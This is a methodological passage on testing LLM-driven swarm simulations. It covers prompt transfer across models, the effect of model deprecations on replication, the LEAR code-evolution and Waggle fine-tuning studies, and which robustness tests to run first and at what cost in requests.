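*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) shows how unpredictably a prompt optimized for one model can affect others. An optimizer wrote prompts for solving chess puzzles with one model, and the study tested them unchanged on other models. The prompt for Jev 1.13 improved all seven others, and it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro above its best score with prompts optimized for it. The prompt for a Flash Lite model brought the largest gain on its own model but made five of the others worse.

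Part of that contrast may be luck, because the researchers picked each model's prompt by its score in a single run on the test puzzles. The gains on the original models are therefore probably overstated. The scores on other models are more trustworthy because they were not used to choose the prompts. The chess puzzles are also independent of one another, like the tasks in most research on prompt optimization, so these results are not evidence about agents that change one another's surroundings.

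The question is becoming urgent for the swarm experiments because OpenAI is retiring the models they used. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, though programs could still call it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list from August 2026 gives 23 October as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 version. By November, OpenAI had set 14 January 2027 as the last day for the two remaining dated versions and for GPT-4o mini, which was used to choose between two paths to food. GPT-5 mini, which was used to advise the foraging robots, shuts down on 11 December 2026.

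OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. Some customers may be able to keep access by paying for dedicated capacity. The paper on the ants and birds names "GPT-4o" without a dated version, so someone who reruns the experiment before January can't tell from the paper which version to use.

After that date, nobody without special access will be able to check the published results directly. If a replication with GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends, fails, the original finding could be wrong, or the new model could just respond to the prompt differently. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the answers while both are available. For the ant simulation, saving GPT-4o's responses to 2,880 requests would preserve almost everything it contributes to the final colony.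 Its contribution to the bird simulation is harder to preserve, because the prompts contain coordinates and headings that rarely repeat.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with published weights and storing the exact version they used. They would also need to record the software and settings, which can change the output when two answers are nearly tied.

### The same pattern from different prompts

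Even if the final ant prompt passed all these tests, that wouldn't show that trails explain the food collection. Ten ants that wandered outwards and came home by nest scent would also collect some food without cooperating. Similarly, robots that empty a rich cluster might be following one another's shared locations, or each might be going back to its own last find.

A direct test for the ants would be to replace the pheromone entry in every description with "None". If the colony still collected about 85 units, the trails would have contributed little in runs of this length. If the total fell sharply, the ants would need pheromone, but the test wouldn't identify which sentence about it mattered. A researcher could easily run the same test on the rule-based ants, and comparing the two drops would measure imitation better than the matching totals do.

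Liu and colleagues distinguish three claims that a pattern alone cannot separate: that agents followed a rule, that the group's outcome changed, and that it changed in the way the theory proposes. In their simulation of group discussion, some rules made agents talk more without making the group's opinions more extreme. In their test of contagious cooperation, contributions changed before agents had any cooperation to copy, so contagion could not explain that early change.

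Even a change in the right direction can have more than one cause. In the simulated housing block, the gap between white and Black departure rates widens if more white households leave or if fewer Black households do. Either change would satisfy someone revising a prompt to widen the gap. The researchers therefore use the saved record of every prompt and answer to check which households moved and when.

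### Letting a program revise the rules

Automatic revision can judge each edit by a numerical score instead of relying on the researcher's judgement. *LEAR* (Gurkan, Jwalapuram, Wilensky and colleagues, 2025) does this for NetLogo agents. The language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrites the agents' program code but never steers the agents itself.

In each round, ten agents, each with its own rule, collect food for 500 steps. The starting rule is much like the wiggle and forward step of Wilensky's ants. Afterwards, the system picks a parent, favouring successful agents, and Llama writes a modified version of the parent's code. A checker looks for errors and gives Llama up to two chances to correct them. The new agent then replaces the one that collected least. A full run has 300 rounds.

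With one new agent per round and at most two corrections, a run of this method needs only 300 to 900 requests to the language model (more if Llama first writes the rule in plain language), compared with 50,000 for a single test of an ant prompt. The result is ordinary code, so anyone can delete a line and run it again without further requests to the model.

Wording still matters, because Llama also works from a prompt. Asking it to add comments explaining its code gave the highest scores in all three test environments. Scores were lowest when it revised a plain-language description and then translated that into code. One version of this procedure had no worked examples in its prompts, and in an environment with both food and poison it ended with agents that avoided everything and scored zero.

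One of the worked examples contradicts the rest of its prompt. The prompt defines the first number in an agent's list as the distance to food on its left, but the example turns the agent right when that number shows food. Yet a single example generally improved results, and adding a second one, which turns the agent the correct way, made no noticeable difference. Selection may explain this, because an agent that turns away from its food collects little and its rule tends to die out. When a faulty prompt steers an ant directly, no such selection removes the errors.

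Gurkan and colleagues did very little held-out testing. They repeated each experiment with five seeds, but the scores come from the evolving agents themselves, in the environment where they evolved. New food appears at random places, so a rule can't simply memorise a layout. But the researchers did not report testing a finished rule in another environment, and they call for a wider range of environments. They also rewarded agents individually. Ten agents that each search efficiently can do well without any collective pattern, so LEAR hasn't yet shown that this method can discover something like a trail.

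### Training the model and leaving the prompt alone

In *Waggle* (September 2026), Zou, Zhu and colleagues trained the model instead of revising the prompt. Every agent gets the same short, fixed instruction. They trained a small set of extra weights for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 6,912 local situations, each paired with a decision by GPT-4o. All agents in a swarm run the same trained model and have no names, roles or knowledge of the group's size.

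The training tasks included chasing a target, foraging on a grid, and solving problems in which each agent holds one piece of the information and can message only a few neighbours.

The model trained to imitate GPT-4o was still sensitive to how its input was presented. When Zou and colleagues shuffled and relabelled an agent's list of neighbours, the model made an equivalent decision only 72% of the time. They then added a training term that penalises such differences, and agreement rose to 95%. They reduced the effect of presentation through training, whereas the ant researchers had to rewrite the prompt. But the extra training covered only order and labels, so it is unknown whether the model's decisions would stay equivalent if its instruction were paraphrased.

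A second term trains the model to predict how its surroundings will change. The researchers tested all four combinations, a kind of test the ant prompts never had. The table shows how often a group recovered after new evidence contradicted its earlier decision.

| | Without the prediction term | With the prediction term |
|---|---|---|
| Without the consistency term | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| With the consistency term | 82.0% | 88.5% |

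The two terms add 2 and 6 points separately and 8.5 points together, so their effects seem almost independent. The 95% interval for the combined gain is 2 to 15 points, so how much each term contributes is uncertain.

Zou and colleagues held out much more for testing. All the scored cases and seeds were new, and so were some of the tasks. With 64 agents, the trained model scored 7.7 on flocking, a task it was not trained on, and a hand-written rule scored 6.5. When they doubled the group to 128 agents without retraining, the model's success rate on the shared-information problems fell from 68.5% to 56.8%, and the hand-written rule's fell from 15.4% to 8.6%.

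That comparison also shows why seeds matter. In the paper's main experiment, the trained model solved 58.2% of these problems with 64 agents, about 10 points less than in the later runs. Comparing the 128-agent result with the earlier figure would have suggested that doubling the group made almost no difference.

The hardest test applied the frozen model to problems on networks, such as electing a leader or choosing colours so that no two neighbours match. It solved 61%, against 55% for the hand-written rule and 48% for Qwen3-4B without the training. The move still required a new task description, new code to translate the agents' decisions, and a tie-breaker. Each agent received a private random number, and the description mentioned that smaller numbers could settle ties. Without the tie-breaker, the leader-election score fell from 0.80 to 0.50, because identical agents in matching positions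 have no way to choose one of themselves, however well trained they are.

The trained weights fit only Qwen3-4B, whereas a prompt can at least be pasted into another model. Zou and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 3.1 8B and got similar improvements, which is evidence that the method works on other models.

| Work | What changes during revision | What the researchers kept for testing |
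|---|---|---|
| Jimenez-Romero and colleagues | Prompt, by hand | Five scored runs of the final prompt, with the same task and model |
| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* | Prompt, by program | New questions |
| *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* | Prompt, by program | New tasks on new topics, with the same score |
| *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* | Prompt, by program | Other models, on the same puzzles |
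| Gurkan and colleagues | Agents' program code | No separate test of the finished rules |
| Zou and colleagues | Model weights | New cases and seeds, larger groups, new tasks |

### Which tests to run first

It makes sense to test a promising prompt with new seeds first, because that is the cheapest test and a prompt that fails it isn't worth paraphrasing. The table gives estimated costs for the ant colony, assuming five runs per condition and no stored answers.

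| Test | Example | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | The final prompt, unchanged | 50,000 |
| Paraphrases | Five rewordings with the same meaning | 250,000 |
| Removal of single edits | Eight prompts, each without one edit | 400,000 |
| Another model | The three tests above, repeated | 700,000 |
| A changed environment | Three new food layouts and one colony of 100 ants, with both models | 1.3 million |

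Before the new runs begin, the researcher should choose the measure and decide how large a difference would matter. With five new runs, the researcher would detect a collapse in foraging but could miss a loss of 10 units.

Someone other than the prompt's author should confirm that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and the researcher should report every paraphrase, including those that perform badly. If the results vary widely, the claim applies only to the original wording, not to the rule it expresses. Removing edits one at a time then shows which parts of the prompt the colony depends on.

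An initial test on another model takes only 50,000 requests, but a failure is hard to interpret because the model may be unable to do the task or may need one more clarification in the prompt. Rerunning the paraphrases and removals helps to distinguish the two. A researcher who revises the prompt for the new model is starting another round of fitting and needs new seeds for it.

If the model's answers were stored, testing new layouts and larger colonies would require no extra requests, as long as the ants can't sense anything new. The most revealing change may be to let the ants run until the nearest pile is empty. The final prompt includes an instruction for ants without food to follow the strongest pheromone, but none for a trail that leads to nothing. The ants could keep returning to the empty pile until the scent evaporates.
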